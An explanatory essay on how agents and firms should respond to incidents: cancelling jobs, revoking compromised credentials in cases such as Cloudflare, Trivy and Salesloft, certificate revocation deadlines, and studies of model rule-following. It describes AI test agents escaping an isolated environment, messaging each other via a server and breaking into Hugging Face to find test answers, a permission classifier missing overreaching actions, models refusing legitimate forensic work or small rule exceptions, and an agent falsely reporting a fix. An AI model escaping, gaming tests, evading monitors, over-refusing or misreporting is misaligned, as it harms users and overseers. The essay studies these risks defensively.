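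Anthropic's "cancel my job" incident, in which the agent chose the job with the most similar name, shows the opposite danger. Suppose the user's job and a colleague's similarly named job each cost $40 an hour, and the colleague's has been running for 70 hours. Canceling the colleague's job wastes $2,800 of computing and leaves the user's job running. Asking which job the user meant takes perhaps five minutes, during which the user's job costs about $3. The words "cancel my job" didn't indicate an emergency that would justify guessing.

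The agent can often work out which job the user means without asking. Clusters normally record who started each job, so the agent can list the user's own jobs and ask only if there is more than one. By default, Anthropic's permission classifier blocks changes to shared jobs that the agent didn't create. This protects colleagues, but it may also delay a correct cancellation if the user started the job by hand. The classifier isn't shown the results of the agent's searches, so it can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a list from one it made up. The user can help by including the job number in the request.

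Anthropic also has a way to stop the agent itself. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the model and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running without an interface for asking, the system terminates the process. Unlike Yue's messages, this doesn't need the agent's cooperation. But it counts only the actions that the classifier blocks, so an agent whose deletions all got through would never reach the limit. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of agents going too far, the classifier let 17% through.

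### When a pause is enough

A pause is enough if it stops all further damage, lasts until someone has fixed the cause, and does little harm itself. Freezing the firm's invoice program usually meets these conditions. No more invoices go out, and the program's memory may still contain the list of customers who received a wrong one. A forced stop would erase that list, so pausing is better even if the developer later decides to end the program.

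If the frozen program has locked the order database, the shop can't take orders, and the pause costs money every minute. In that case the agent should ask the program to exit, and force it to end if it doesn't. How long the agent should wait before forcing it depends on the rate of damage. At $10 a minute, giving the program 30 seconds to save its work costs $5. At Knight's average rate of loss, the same 30 seconds would have cost about $5 million.

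A full stop is also necessary when a pause won't hold, such as when a service manager restarts the frozen program or a spend cap is about to lift automatically. And sometimes there is no time to find the right process to pause. Freezing the OpenClaw process would have protected Yue's inbox just as well as killing it did, but she would have had to find it among everything else running on the computer while the deletions continued.

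Blocking the harm a program causes is sometimes easier than finding the program. Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the market and then taken all day to find the server that its technician had missed. In the $600-an-hour example, the agent can deactivate the key that the program uses to call the AI service. The program may keep crashing and restarting, but once the service rejects the key, it can't spend any more money through that key.

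## Compromised accounts: why partial revocation lets the attacker back in

Blocking one key stops a runaway program that has only that key, but an intruder in a firm's systems usually has several ways in, and any that still works may be enough to regain the rest.

Suppose the small firm's manager discovers that a stranger has been sending messages from her email account. She tells the agent, "Somebody's in my email, change the password." The agent changes it and reports that the account is safe, but whether it is safe depends on what other access the intruder has.

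| Way in | How it works | Does a new password close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The intruder logs in as the manager | Yes |
| Session | After a login, the email service gives the browser a token so that it needn't ask for the password on every page | Only if the service also ends old sessions |
| Connected app | The manager once let another program, such as a calendar, read her mail, and that program has its own token | Often not |
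| Service account | An account for a program instead of a person, such as the one that backs up all the staff's mail | No |
| Added account | The intruder has used administrator rights to create a new user | No |
| Remote-control program | Software on the manager's laptop lets the intruder operate it | No, and the intruder may see the new password |

If the agent closes all of these except the backup program's service account, the intruder can still read everyone's mail, including messages with links for resetting other passwords.

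When a firm has many credentials to replace, revocation has to be almost perfect to keep an attacker out. If the firm must replace 1,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 1−0.999^1000, or about 63%. To get that chance below 5%, the firm would have to miss fewer than one in about 20,000. Partial revocation can still limit the damage, since some missed credentials open nothing of value, but an intruder with a stolen list can try every entry.

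### Containment, eradication and recovery

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST issued it to replace an older handbook on security incidents. It distinguishes three kinds of work:

- Containment prevents the incident from expanding, for example by moving an infected computer to an isolated network.
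- Eradication removes the intruder's entry points and means of staying. Staff delete malicious software, disable breached accounts and fix the weaknesses that the intruder exploited.
- Recovery returns systems to normal operation and confirms that they work. It includes restoring clean backups, rebuilding machines and changing passwords.

In the email example, suspending the manager's account would contain the problem if the intruder had no access elsewhere. Eradication would mean ending the sessions, removing the connected app and cleaning the laptop. Changing the password is also part of eradication, but on its own it leaves the intruder with access.

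Containment suits an agent that defaults to the least destructive action, because somebody can reactivate a suspended account or reconnect an isolated computer. NIST suggests deciding how long each containment measure should last, from an emergency fix that staff must remove within hours to a permanent fix. Eradication suits such an agent less well, because it permanently disables many things, including some that look harmless.

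NIST tells organizations to search thoroughly for signs of the intruder, on other possible targets as well as the machines they already know are compromised. If they search superficially, the incident may continue elsewhere indefinitely without their knowledge.

### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

On October 18, 2023, thousands of credentials belonging to Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, leaked in a breach at Okta, a company that manages staff logins for other firms. Cloudflare replaced all but four of them.

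In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, the company's own account, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report that staff had not revoked one access token and three service accounts because they believed that nobody used them. That belief was a good reason to revoke them, since disabling an unused credential breaks nothing.

On November 15, the intruder used the token and one of the service accounts to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database. The next day, the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's and would still work if Cloudflare removed the service account. The records the intruder opened included some about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On November 22, the intruder installed remote-control software on the server.

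Cloudflare's security team received an automatic alert at 16:00 UTC on November 23, two minutes after the intruder had given the service account more rights. The team then closed the ways in one after another:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 23, 16:35 | The team deactivates the service account |
| 17:23 | The team finds the fake employee account and deactivates it |
| 21:31 | The team blocks the intruder's known internet addresses |
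| November 24, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 11:59 | The team removes the remote-control software |

Deactivating the service account was the narrowest response to the alert. If the team had stopped there, the intruder would still have had the fake account and the software. The last sign of activity came 18 hours after the deactivation.

The intruder had looked at 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them onto the server. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left the company, so it treated them as stolen. It says that customer data and systems were unaffected, and that its access controls and physical security keys kept the intruder out of everything important. CrowdStrike, a security firm Cloudflare hired to investigate separately, found nothing Cloudflare had missed.

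Cloudflare's cleanup was far larger than the break-in. Much of the company's technical staff worked on it from November 27 to January 5. They replaced all of the more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled every machine in the global network. The company also replaced the equipment in a new data center in Brazil, although the intruder had failed to get in there and the manufacturers had found nothing wrong with it.

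NIST says that replacing hardware may be necessary when a highly sophisticated intruder's methods aren't fully known. Cloudflare believed its intruders were working for a government, so its caution was understandable. Most firms couldn't afford that response, though, and revoking four more credentials in October would have been much cheaper.

### How Trivy's attackers got back in

Trivy is a free program that checks other software for known security weaknesses. Many companies run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their product, so anyone who can tamper with Trivy can reach the secrets of the companies that use it.

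Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes two compromises of Trivy, which the company maintains. In late February 2026, attackers stole an access token with extensive rights. Trivy's team disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced credentials, but the replacement was "not fully comprehensive", and some of the attackers' credentials still worked. On March 19, the attackers used them to publish a version of Trivy that stole secrets from anyone who ran it.

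The team removed the malicious files about three hours later and considered the attack contained. The three-hour figure may be too low, because Aqua tells users to treat one of the tampered components as dangerous until 05:40 the next morning, nine hours after the time it gives for containment. On March 22 the attackers published more malicious versions, and that evening they made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Aqua then locked down all the automated actions, service accounts and tokens in its open-source organization.

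The order in which the team revoked and replaced credentials may have mattered as much as the ones it missed. According to OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the team did not revoke all the credentials at once. An attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new secrets as the team issued them. The entry presents this as a possibility, and Aqua mentions only credentials that had stayed valid. If it did happen, the team may have had to replace the new secrets as well.

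Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* therefore advises revoking everything at once before issuing replacements. (Docker runs a library of ready-made software packages, where the attackers published some of their malicious versions.) With a single leaked key, the compromised firm does the same by deactivating the old key before moving its programs to a new one. With hundreds of credentials, it may have to stop a large part of its business for a while.

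The incident also disrupted other organizations. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) describes how the foundation, which supports many open-source projects, switched off a whole category of outside add-ons while it investigated. It warned its projects that their builds might fail and that they would have to request approval for the add-ons they needed. Aqua told users whose systems might have run a tampered version to replace every secret those systems could reach. Aqua says its paid products were unaffected because it builds them on separate systems.

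### Disconnecting a whole service

When attackers stole credentials from the software company Salesloft in August 2025, Salesloft cut off all its customers' connections between Drift and Salesforce instead of looking for the stolen tokens. Drift is Salesloft's chatbot for company websites. It used a separate token for each company and could write to that company's account at Salesforce, where many firms store their customer records. The attackers used these tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies.

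Salesloft revoked the Drift connections to Salesforce for all its customers on August 20. This closed that route even for customers who didn't yet know they were victims. Cloudflare (2025), one of those customers, learned of the attack three days later.

The revocation came too late to protect Cloudflare's data. An intruder had been in its Salesforce account since August 12 and copied the text of its customer support cases on August 17, in just over three minutes. The intruder then deleted the record of the copying job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the events from other logs.

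Cloudflare went further than its supplier. It disabled the Drift account, removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions, and disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce, although the attackers had come in only through Drift. On August 26 it began reconnecting these services one by one, with new secrets and stricter controls, and it now replaces the secrets weekly.

Salesloft's customers lost the connection between their chatbot and their customer records, and those that followed Cloudflare's example lost other connections too. Cloudflare doesn't say how much money or working time this took. It also had to search the stolen text for passwords and keys that its customers had pasted into support requests. It found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

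Disconnecting everything is easier when the connections can be rebuilt. Cloudflare's customer records stayed in Salesforce throughout, so it temporarily lost the use of some services but didn't lose any records. A full disconnection is therefore more of a temporary measure than it looks, even though it disables more than revoking a few suspicious tokens would. However, a customer who doesn't know why a service was disconnected may reconnect it. Salesloft posted a notice on its website on August 20, but Cloudflare had no indication at the time that the notice applied to it.

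### Containing the agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, looking for answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, an earlier OpenAI post (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

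| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to a test run and advise that stopping the run isn't required |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI removes a shared credential from new research jobs and blocks the weak points it has found |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
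| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw in the server's software |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face has closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the affected credentials and begun a wider replacement as a precaution |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and starts revoking credentials |
| July 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it has found, learns that they are already revoked, and realizes that its own agents were responsible |
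| July 21 | OpenAI announces strict controls on its infrastructure, at the cost of slower research |
| By July 28 | OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model most involved, and restricted researchers' access to it |

The June 27 decision was the mildest available, and it turned out badly. Stopping the run would have lost some testing time but would have been easy to reverse. OpenAI also controlled the computers the intruders were running on, an advantage that the victim of an outside attack lacks.

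OpenAI's response on July 5 was much stronger, but it dealt only with the routes its staff had found. Revoking more credentials would not have been enough, because the agents later used a flaw that nobody knew about. A longer pause in testing would have prevented the break-in, and closer monitoring might have caught it. OpenAI says its incident response leaders underestimated the problem because they didn't yet understand that the agents were passing messages to one another through the server.

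In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, one of the security firm's advisers, calls the lack of extra monitoring "nothing short of negligence" because OpenAI's security team already knew that the agents were targeting this server. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Williams has the stronger argument, even though hindsight makes the July 8 escape look more predictable than it was. OpenAI could have monitored a known target without knowing which flaw the agents would use next.

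IANS also says that OpenAI repeated in its August 26 report that it would pause some training projects while it improves security. IANS's advisers recommend deciding in advance when an agent's unexpected behavior counts as an incident. Staff would then isolate the agent automatically and investigate before restoring its access. Under such a rule, the on-call staff on June 27 wouldn't have had to judge whether the run seemed dangerous enough to stop.

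Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials before it knew who the attacker was, but it did need to know which credentials the agents had touched. To find out, it used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which it estimates took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers.

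### The case against acting early

In September 2020, the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States also warned, in joint advisory AA20-245A, against revoking access too soon. The full text appears in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020).

The agencies list "preemptive credential resets" among common mistakes. An intruder probably has several credentials, and may have access to the directory that controls every account. If staff reset only the passwords they know about, the intruder can switch to others or create new ones. Blocking the intruder's internet addresses has a similar drawback, because the intruder can easily get new ones and staff can no longer watch the old ones.

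Acting early also alerts the intruder. The intruder may then hide, or do more damage while there is still time, for instance by setting off ransomware, which locks a firm's files until it pays. The agencies therefore want investigators to collect evidence first, then choose measures that don't reveal the discovery.

Acting early can also destroy evidence. A computer's memory shows which programs are running and what they are connected to, and switching the machine off erases this information. Reinstalling the computer also overwrites its disk. If the agent responds to "clean up that infected laptop" by wiping it, the firm may never learn which passwords the intruder took or which other machines they reached from it. The most destructive reading of the request can therefore leave the intruder with as much access as a partial revocation does.

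This is good advice for a large organization with trained investigators and an intruder who is quietly collecting information. It is harder to apply to a small firm, which may have nobody who can watch an intruder without being noticed. The agencies also don't say how often early resets make things worse. CISA has since moved its announcement of the advisory (CISA, 2020) to an archive of material that may not reflect current policy. The advice may still be sound, but it is worth comparing with newer guidance.

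NIST's 2025 guidance leaves more room for early action. It calls for balancing quick recovery against the value of watching the intruder or investigating further. It also warns that a deliberate delay "can be dangerous", because the intruder could gain more rights or break into other systems, and recommends talking to the legal department before delaying.

The two documents disagree less than they seem to. In the advisory, the agencies object to resets that cover only some of the intruder's credentials, the same mistake Cloudflare and Aqua made. They later recommend resetting every compromised account and device, but they don't say how much damage a firm should accept while it finds them all.

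### Isolate and copy first, then revoke everything together

The best sequence in most cases is to stop the intruder from doing more, save the evidence, and then close every way in at once:

1. Isolate the affected machines from the network but leave them running. If cutting them off would alert an intruder who has other ways in, staff can reduce what the affected accounts are allowed to do, which the 2020 advisory also suggests.
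2. Copy the memory, disks and logs to a place that the intruder can't reach. Staff should discuss the incident through some other channel than the compromised network, since an intruder may be reading along, as Cloudflare's did with the records of its Okta response.
3. List every way in, including sessions, connected apps, service accounts and new users. Anything that might have leaked belongs on the list, even if nobody seems to use it.
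4. Revoke everything on the list together, then issue replacements from a machine that is known to be clean.
5. Watch for attempts to use the old credentials, and for accounts or programs that nobody recognizes.

Staff can't always revoke all the old credentials at once. On many Windows networks, for example, they have to reset one central account's password twice because the system remembers the last two, and the first reset must spread through the network before they start the second. Whatever the timing, no old credential should still be able to reach the place where the firm stores the new ones.

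Revoking everything can also lock out the firm, so before starting, the agent should make sure that a person has a working administrator login created on a clean device. If the agent's own access token was stored on a compromised machine, somebody else has to revoke that token too and confirm the result.

### When waiting for the full picture is the mistake

Whether to wait before revoking access depends mainly on how fast the intruder is doing damage. In an invented example, a small firm needs 48 hours to find every way in. If it immediately revokes only the access it knows about, the intruder has a 50% chance of returning and causing $200,000 of damage. If it finishes the investigation first, that chance falls to 10%. Isolating the affected systems stops the damage but costs $300 an hour in lost business.

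| Option | Intruder does $100 of damage an hour | Intruder does $10,000 of damage an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the known ways in at once | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Watch for 48 hours, then revoke everything | $24,800 | $500,000 |
| Isolate for 48 hours, then revoke everything | $34,400 | $34,400 |

Watching costs the least when the intruder is slow, as the 2020 advisory implies, but by far the most when the intruder is fast. Waiting without isolation costs more than isolation once the damage passes $300 an hour, and more than an immediate partial revocation once it passes about $1,670 an hour.

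Isolation does well in both columns, but only if it blocks every route the intruder could use. If the intruder has another way in and realizes what is happening, the chance of a return may stay at 50%. Isolation then costs $114,400, slightly more than revoking the known credentials at once. A firm that isn't sure which systems the intruder can reach should therefore isolate more systems than it thinks necessary.

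Waiting to learn the full scope of a breach is a mistake when the intruder is already copying, deleting or encrypting data, or when the harm is spreading to other people. The theft from Cloudflare's Salesforce account took about three minutes, too short for any investigation to finish. While the tampered version of Trivy was available, anyone who ran it could have secrets stolen, so taking it down at once was right even though Aqua didn't yet know how the attackers had got back in.

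A firm gains nothing by holding back to keep its discovery secret once the intruder knows about it. If the manager has already written to everyone in her address book to say that someone hijacked her account, the intruder has probably read the message. Waiting also doesn't help a firm that has no logs and no investigator, because it won't learn anything more. It should assume that the intruder has stolen every credential they could have reached.

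An agent should also check whether it has permission to act. The manager's request for a new password doesn't clearly authorize the agent to suspend her colleagues' accounts or shut down the backup program. NIST recommends giving people the authority they need to respond to incidents in advance, and a firm can do the same for its agent, at least for steps that are easy to reverse. Without that authority, the agent has to ask first.

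For her own mailbox, speed and completeness hardly conflict. In about ten minutes, the agent can save the login history and the list of connected apps, then sign out every session, remove the apps she doesn't recognize and change the password. She should choose the new password on a different device in case the intruder is watching her laptop. The agent can then tell her that it has closed every route into the mailbox that it found, and that somebody still needs to examine the laptop and the backup program's account.

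## Faulty website certificates: a fixed deadline for revocation

Under industry rules, a company that has issued a faulty website certificate must revoke it within 24 hours or five days, however much disruption that causes. A firm with an intruder in its systems, by contrast, can decide how long to watch before it revokes the stolen access.

A website certificate is a file that a site sends to each visitor's browser. It links the site's name, such as example.com, to a public key, so the browser can check that it has reached the real site. The site's owner keeps the matching private key secret. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the name, and browsers accept certificates only from authorities they trust. A criminal with a certificate for a bank's name could impersonate the bank without the browser detecting it.

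A certificate authority revokes a certificate by adding its serial number to a public list. Programs that check the list then reject the certificate, so visitors may see a warning instead of the site, and a payment terminal may be unable to connect to its server. The site keeps all its data and works again once the owner installs a new certificate.

### Two deadlines

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules in the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) sets the deadlines for revocation.

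| Deadline | Examples of reasons for revocation |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | The owner asks for it; somebody else has the private key; the authority's check of who controls the name was unreliable |
| Five days, preferably 24 hours | Somebody misused the certificate; it contains wrong information; the authority broke another of the Forum's rules when issuing it |

Disruption to customers can affect the date of revocation, but only within these limits. The authority should consider the consequences for the site's owner and visitors. It might therefore give a hospital four days to replace a certificate with a misspelled address, but it cannot give six.

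The Forum also bars authorities from suspending a certificate, and a revoked one must stay on the list until after its expiry date. An authority therefore can't switch a certificate off while it investigates and then switch it back on, as the developer could with her leaked key.

### DigiCert's missing underscore

In July 2024, DigiCert, a large certificate authority, found that it had issued 83,267 certificates to 6,807 customers through a process with a faulty check. *DigiCert: Random value in CNAME without underscore prefix* (Rowley) is an account of the incident from the head of the company's compliance team.

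A customer could prove control of example.com by creating a new internet name under it, made from a random string that DigiCert supplied. The string had to begin with an underscore. From 2019 until June 2024, part of DigiCert's system neither added the underscore nor checked for it.

The underscore matters because some services let anyone register a name under theirs, such as ann.example.com, but reserve names that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, a user could have registered DigiCert's random string and obtained a certificate for the service's own name. In its notice to customers, DigiCert (2024) described the risk as an accidental match between the string and an existing name, and called the odds practically negligible. A commenter on Rowley's report pointed out that an attacker could create the match on purpose, although DigiCert's report doesn't mention anyone exploiting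 this.

DigiCert told customers that it had to revoke the certificates within 24 hours, "without exception". Its records didn't show which customers had included the underscore anyway, so it planned to revoke some certificates that weren't faulty too. It could have processed all the revocations in about an hour and a half.

The events of the next few days are in Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322*:

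| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 29, 02:17 | DigiCert publishes a preliminary report and says it expects no delay |
| 22:36 | It notifies customers and starts counting the 24 hours |
| July 30, 02:10–12:56 | It discusses the effect on critical services with browser makers and customers |
| 19:01 | A US court temporarily forbids it to revoke the certificates of one customer, Alegeus Technologies |
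| 19:52 | It decides to allow up to 120 hours for all the certificates |
| August 1 | It gives up trying to sort urgent requests for delay from ordinary ones |
| August 3 | It finishes revoking the certificates |

The court order covered only Alegeus's websites. DigiCert attributes the general delay to its talks about customers that run critical services, including hospitals and telecommunications networks. Google's Chrome team agreed that these customers faced real difficulties but said it had no authority to grant exceptions.

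After DigiCert accepted one reason for delay, many other customers asked for more time. Staff had to judge these requests while helping customers replace their certificates, and they ran out of time. Tim Hollebeek, who took over DigiCert's response, wrote that the most common reason customers gave was "not enough time". He considered that reason invalid, but those customers still got the longer deadline.

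Even the starting time was open to dispute. DigiCert counted from when it had a list of the affected certificates, about 20 hours after its preliminary report, but the Forum counts from when the authority receives notice of the problem.

### How Entrust lost the browsers' trust

DigiCert took five days, but Entrust, another authority, took far longer over a less serious fault. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lists the incidents in *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). About 26,668 Entrust certificates lacked a required link to the company's published practices. Entrust argued that this had no effect on security and that revocation would harm its customers. It kept issuing certificates with the same fault and proposed changing the rule instead.

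Entrust later agreed to revoke them. The deadline was five days, but by May 1, 2024, weeks after learning of the fault, it had revoked only 55%. In a second incident, it had revoked 26% of 1,176 certificates, and its reasons for the delay included staff workload and customers' end-of-quarter freezes on system changes.

In a letter that May, Mozilla called the original faults "relatively minor" and said that Entrust's poor response had made them substantially worse. Entrust had also broken similar promises before. In 2020 it had promised not to decide against revocation again and to plan for the 24-hour and five-day limits.

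In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after October 31, a cutoff that Google moved to November 11 in a September update. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) followed in July, with a cutoff of November 30. Late revocation was an important part of Mozilla's complaint, alongside poor reporting and broken promises. Google cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments, without singling out late revocation. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blamed a misreading of the rules and called some of the resulting errors "non-security related".

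The browser makers let existing Entrust certificates work until they expired, at most 398 days after issue, which gave customers time to move to another authority. SSLMate describes this as a way to wind down an authority that isn't immediately dangerous. This was sensible because the browser makers wanted Entrust to stop issuing certificates and could achieve that without breaking thousands of working sites.

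Browser makers have not removed an authority over a single delay. Chrome's team told DigiCert that the July delay alone was not grounds for enforcement, although DigiCert had already missed a five-day deadline that May. Browser makers decide case by case what happens to an authority that misses the fixed deadline.

### Whether a good reason should be enough

A single case shows the argument against a fixed deadline. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that somebody exploits a faulty certificate during four extra days, causing $1 million of damage. The delay then has an expected cost of $10. If revoking the certificate on time takes a hospital's appointment system offline for two days, the harm is certain and may fall on patients, who had no part in the mistake. The argument is even stronger for Entrust's missing link, because it's hard to see how a criminal could have used it.

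The argument for a fixed deadline is that repeated delays discourage customers from automating certificate replacement. Suppose an online shop loses $300 for every hour it is offline. It needs 72 hours to replace its certificates by hand and gets 24 hours' notice, so a revocation takes it offline for 48 hours and costs $14,400. If this happens once every five years, the average cost is $2,880 a year, and software that replaces certificates automatically for $1,000 a year is worth buying. If the authority grants a long enough delay nine times out of ten, the average cost falls to $288 a year, and the shop has no financial reason to buy the software.

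Each of those delays may be justified, but the shop still won't be ready when criminals steal its private key. The authority must then either take the shop offline or leave visitors exposed to an impostor. If thousands of customers are equally unprepared, the authority will be under pressure to delay again, and the 24-hour duty will have no effect in practice.

The authority is also a poor judge of when to delay revocation. Its income comes from the customers whom revocation would disrupt, not from the visitors who bear most of the risk of a faulty certificate. DigiCert understated the risk from the missing underscore. Entrust seems to have been right that its missing link was harmless, but visitors have no good way to tell which authority to believe.

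Critics in the discussion of DigiCert's delay wanted it to promise never to delay deliberately again. One of them, Tim Callan, worked for Sectigo, a competitor. Another argued that DigiCert would have avoided the affair if it had revoked everything before notifying anyone. That would have followed the rule but cut off the hospitals without warning.

DigiCert wouldn't promise, partly because no certificate authority can prevent a court order. Its lawyers say the court acted about an hour after Alegeus asked, without hearing DigiCert, and that the contract already prohibited such a request. A fixed deadline therefore can't remove every exception.

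The case for the fixed deadline is stronger overall, mainly because DigiCert couldn't sort good reasons from bad ones in the time it had. But the case is much weaker if customers have no practical way to comply. An authority that wants to protect hospitals should find out before an emergency which customers can't replace a certificate quickly, and help them or move them to another arrangement. For example, systems that connect only to an organization's own machines could use private certificates, which the Forum's deadlines don't cover.

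### Preparing for the next mass revocation

In the shop example, the time offline is the time needed to replace the certificates minus the notice. A longer deadline reduces the time offline but leaves the faulty certificates usable for longer, whereas faster replacement reduces it without that risk. If the shop can replace its certificates in 20 hours, 24 hours' notice is enough to avoid any interruption.

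Since 2024, Mozilla and the Forum have focused on preparation. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* describes a policy, in force since March 15, 2025, in which delayed revocation is a major concern. Wilson (2025), in *March 2025 Mozilla News*, adds that authorities' contracts must require customers to cooperate with revocation deadlines. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* required authorities to have a complete plan for mass revocation by September 1, 2025.

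The Forum adopted a similar duty proposed by Mozilla's Ben Wilson (CA/Browser Forum, 2025). Since December 1, 2025, each authority has had to declare publicly that it has such a plan and tests it every year. The plan must include measurable thresholds for activating it, a list of who does what, and a method for reaching customers. DigiCert had trouble reaching its customers because some took its email for a scam and others never saw it.

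The tests must not revoke certificates that customers are using. A participant in the policy discussion *MRSP 3.0* had objected to revoking working certificates just for practice. Simulations avoid needless outages, but they can't show whether thousands of customers would replace their certificates in time.

Shorter certificate lifetimes put more direct pressure on customers. The table shows the Forum's maximum lifetimes and the resulting work for a hypothetical firm that has 50 certificates and spends two hours replacing each one by hand.

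| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Work by hand per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | about 92 hours |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | about 183 hours |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 365 hours |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | about 777 hours |

By 2029, few firms with many certificates will want to replace them by hand, and software that can replace them every few weeks can also do so in an emergency. A shorter lifetime also limits the harm if nobody revokes a faulty certificate. If a firm replaces its certificates steadily, a certificate has on average half its lifetime left when somebody discovers a fault. That is 199 days under the old limit and about 24 days under the 2029 limit.

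Automation has to include a way to trigger early replacement. DigiCert found that some customers with automatic renewal still couldn't replace their certificates within 24 hours. Its main remedy was to support ARI, a feature that lets the authority tell a customer's software to renew early. ARI doesn't help customers without such software, and DigiCert says that offering automation for free hadn't persuaded enough of them to adopt it.

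Chrome's Ryan Dickson suggested a way to avoid some revocations. If an authority checked control of a name by three independent methods and one later proved faulty, the other two might still justify the certificate. The extra checks would take little effort when the certificate was issued and could spare thousands of customers an emergency.

Suppose the small firm's manager forwards a revocation notice to her agent and writes, "Can you get us more time?" Replacing the certificate would solve the problem without a delay, though asking for one looks like the mildest response. The agent should first confirm the notice by logging in to the authority's website directly, in case the email is a scam. It can then create a new private key, obtain a new certificate, install it everywhere the firm uses the old one and check that each service works, so that the revocation doesn't interrupt anything.

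The agent shouldn't ask the authority to revoke the old certificate before the new one works, unless somebody may have stolen the private key. The owner's request starts the 24-hour deadline, and nobody can reverse the revocation. If the key may have been stolen, the agent should tell the manager that waiting gives an impostor more time, and ask whether to request revocation at once.

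## How AI models handle cases that call for an exception

An agent that follows the least-destructive default has to notice when a request needs decisive action instead. In experiments, language models often stick to a written rule that most people would bend, and many lean towards doing nothing when a choice is hard. Most of this evidence comes from written dilemmas, and much less comes from agents that can run commands.

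### Three failures

When the small firm's developer tells the agent to "take care of" the leaked key, the agent can fail her in three ways:

- It refuses to do anything about the key.
- It overwrites the key in the file and reports that the leak is fixed.
- It disables a key, but picks the one that the web shop's payment system uses.

A refusal is the easiest to recover from, because the developer knows that the key still works and can disable it herself. The false report is worse, since it gives her no reason to check. Disabling the wrong key takes the shop's payments offline, which she will soon notice, but she may not realize that the leaked key still works.

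Researchers can measure refusal with just a written question. To catch a false report, they have to compare the agent's final message with the state of the account. To catch an agent acting on the wrong key, they need a second key that it could confuse with the leaked one.

### Rules that people bend

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared people with models in ten everyday scenarios, each with a simple rule and a case that broke it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10. The flour costs $25 in the most extreme of six versions and $10.01 in the mildest. Each of the 303 participants, all in the United States, saw one version of each scenario and answered yes or no. The researchers gave all 60 versions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

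Most people (92.3%) bought the flour at $10.01, 83.3% would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted, and 72.7% would take back a shirt that wasn't in its original condition because it had arrived torn. People also cared how badly a case broke the rule. They mostly approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it.

The models usually refused, however small the exception. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. About 50 people saw each version, so the human refusal rate for any one version could be off by about ten percentage points, but the typical gap between models and people was much larger.

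The majority isn't always right. The study also required a yes or no answer, so nobody could ask the friend about the extra cent, whereas an agent can often ask. The models were most flexible in a few scenarios, including the red-light scenario, which was the closest to an emergency. The study is therefore better evidence that models read rules too literally than that they would leave a leaked key active.

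### Prompting and training

Telling the models to reason from an ethical theory hardly helped. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still refused to pay the extra cent, on the grounds that the friend might be upset. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step narrowed the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Further training on the participants' answers worked much better. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

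| Model | No further training | Training on yes-or-no answers | Training on answers with reasons | Training with reasons, then new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

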